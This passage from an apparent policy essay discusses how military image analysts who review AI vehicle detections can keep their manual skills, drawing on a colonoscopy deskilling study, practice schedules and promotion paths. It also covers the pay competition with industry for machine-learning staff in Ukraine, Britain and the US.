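A medical study comes closer to the analyst's work because it involves finding small objects in video. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths in the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

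That is a loss of about a fifth among experienced doctors, and it is the most worrying result for people who review detections. It does not prove that using the software weakened the doctors' skill, because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use the software at random. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The doctors could also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. No published study appears to have followed military image analysts over several years of working with a detector.

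Units most need people who can find vehicles unaided when an enemy changes its camouflage or jamming cuts off the software. The skill may matter little for spotting trucks on a clear day, if software does that better than people and is always available. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

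But checking a box drawn by the AI is a narrower skill than searching raw video, and people may be able to learn it separately. Kamali and colleagues' half-hour lesson suggests that well-chosen examples can replace some experience. A unit might therefore train most reviewers with examples and keep a smaller group who can search raw imagery.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

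If each of 20 analysts spends an hour of an eight-hour shift viewing raw imagery, that takes up 12.5 percent of the cell's time, equal to two and a half people. Commanders will be tempted to cancel the hour on busy days. They will find it easier to defend if it also produces something useful, such as labels for vehicles the software missed.

Analysts would get better practice from images whose contents are already known, with the software's boxes hidden, than from unselected footage, where missed vehicles are very rare. An analyst who opens 360 tiles in an hour, 36 of them containing vehicles, gets regular practice and can see the right answers afterward. Ten such sessions would cover 360 vehicles, enough to measure the analyst's hit rate to within about five percentage points and show whether it is falling.

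A unit can also make hands-on analysis a step towards promotion. In the Navy's robotics occupation, sailors analyse sensor data one grade before they supervise its processing, and the managers above them validate other people's analysis. Other services could copy this by having new analysts spend their first months on raw imagery. This works only if junior sailors do the analysis themselves instead of just approving what the software finds.

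Novelly reports that Baker hopes an AI agent will one day help train him. A software tutor could give every analyst immediate feedback, which few units have enough senior staff to provide. However, the tutor's answers must come from experienced people or later evidence. If they come from the detection model, the tutor will teach analysts to make the model's mistakes.

### What a newcomer needs to know

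A reviewer of detections needs to know what objects look like in daylight, infrared and radar images, and what is normal in the area. Some statistics is just as useful, because a recruit who knows why most detections in a search of mostly empty land are false alarms will be harder to mislead. The reviewer also has to know which conditions the developers tested, when the law requires another look, and how to write down a doubt so that the next person understands it.

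The Unmanned Systems Forces ask engineers to know Python, common machine-learning tools and intermediate technical English, and to understand overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The US Navy's robotics specialists need less programming but more electronics, networking and Linux. They also need a combined score of at least 222 on four parts of the military aptitude test.

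A degree in AI isn't always necessary. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Who is building Ukrainian AI* reports a survey in which 47 percent of the country's AI specialists had entered the field through courses and self-study, and one in three had been a software developer. Service members can learn programming from a course, but experience with real imagery may be harder to acquire.

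### Where armed forces compete with industry

The competition is strongest for machine-learning, data and security engineers, because companies can use their skills unchanged. In the same Ukrainian survey, 41 percent of AI specialists worked for companies that make their own products, and 2 percent worked in the public sector. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, more than 200 Ukrainian companies now build drones with AI, so even engineers who want to help the war effort can do so outside the army.

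The brigade's pay won't attract machine-learning engineers from industry. Its engineer earns 20,000 to 50,000 hryvnias a month, while a machine gunner in a security platoon, advertised on the same page, earns 70,000 to 100,000. The gunner's higher pay is fair because the job is more dangerous. A1 offers protection from mobilisation, dev.ua reports, which may be worth more than money in wartime. The brigade's engineer serves as a soldier. A1 and the brigades may therefore compete for the same people, who would usually choose the safer job in Kyiv.

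Britain has tried higher pay and shorter training in a related field, cyber operations. In 2025 it offered recruits more than £40,000 a year, with up to £25,000 extra for their skills, and cut basic training from ten weeks to about one month. The U.S. Navy offered its robotics specialists no special pay or re-enlistment bonus when it created the job, although some have to agree to serve longer. A longer commitment keeps people for a few years but may put off those with the best offers elsewhere.

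The US Army's part-time executives avoid the problem by keeping their civilian careers. That works for occasional advice, but a headquarters needs someone on the night shift who knows the model and the area. Graduate training may give the 49B officers that knowledge, but it will also make them more attractive to the companies that sell the software.
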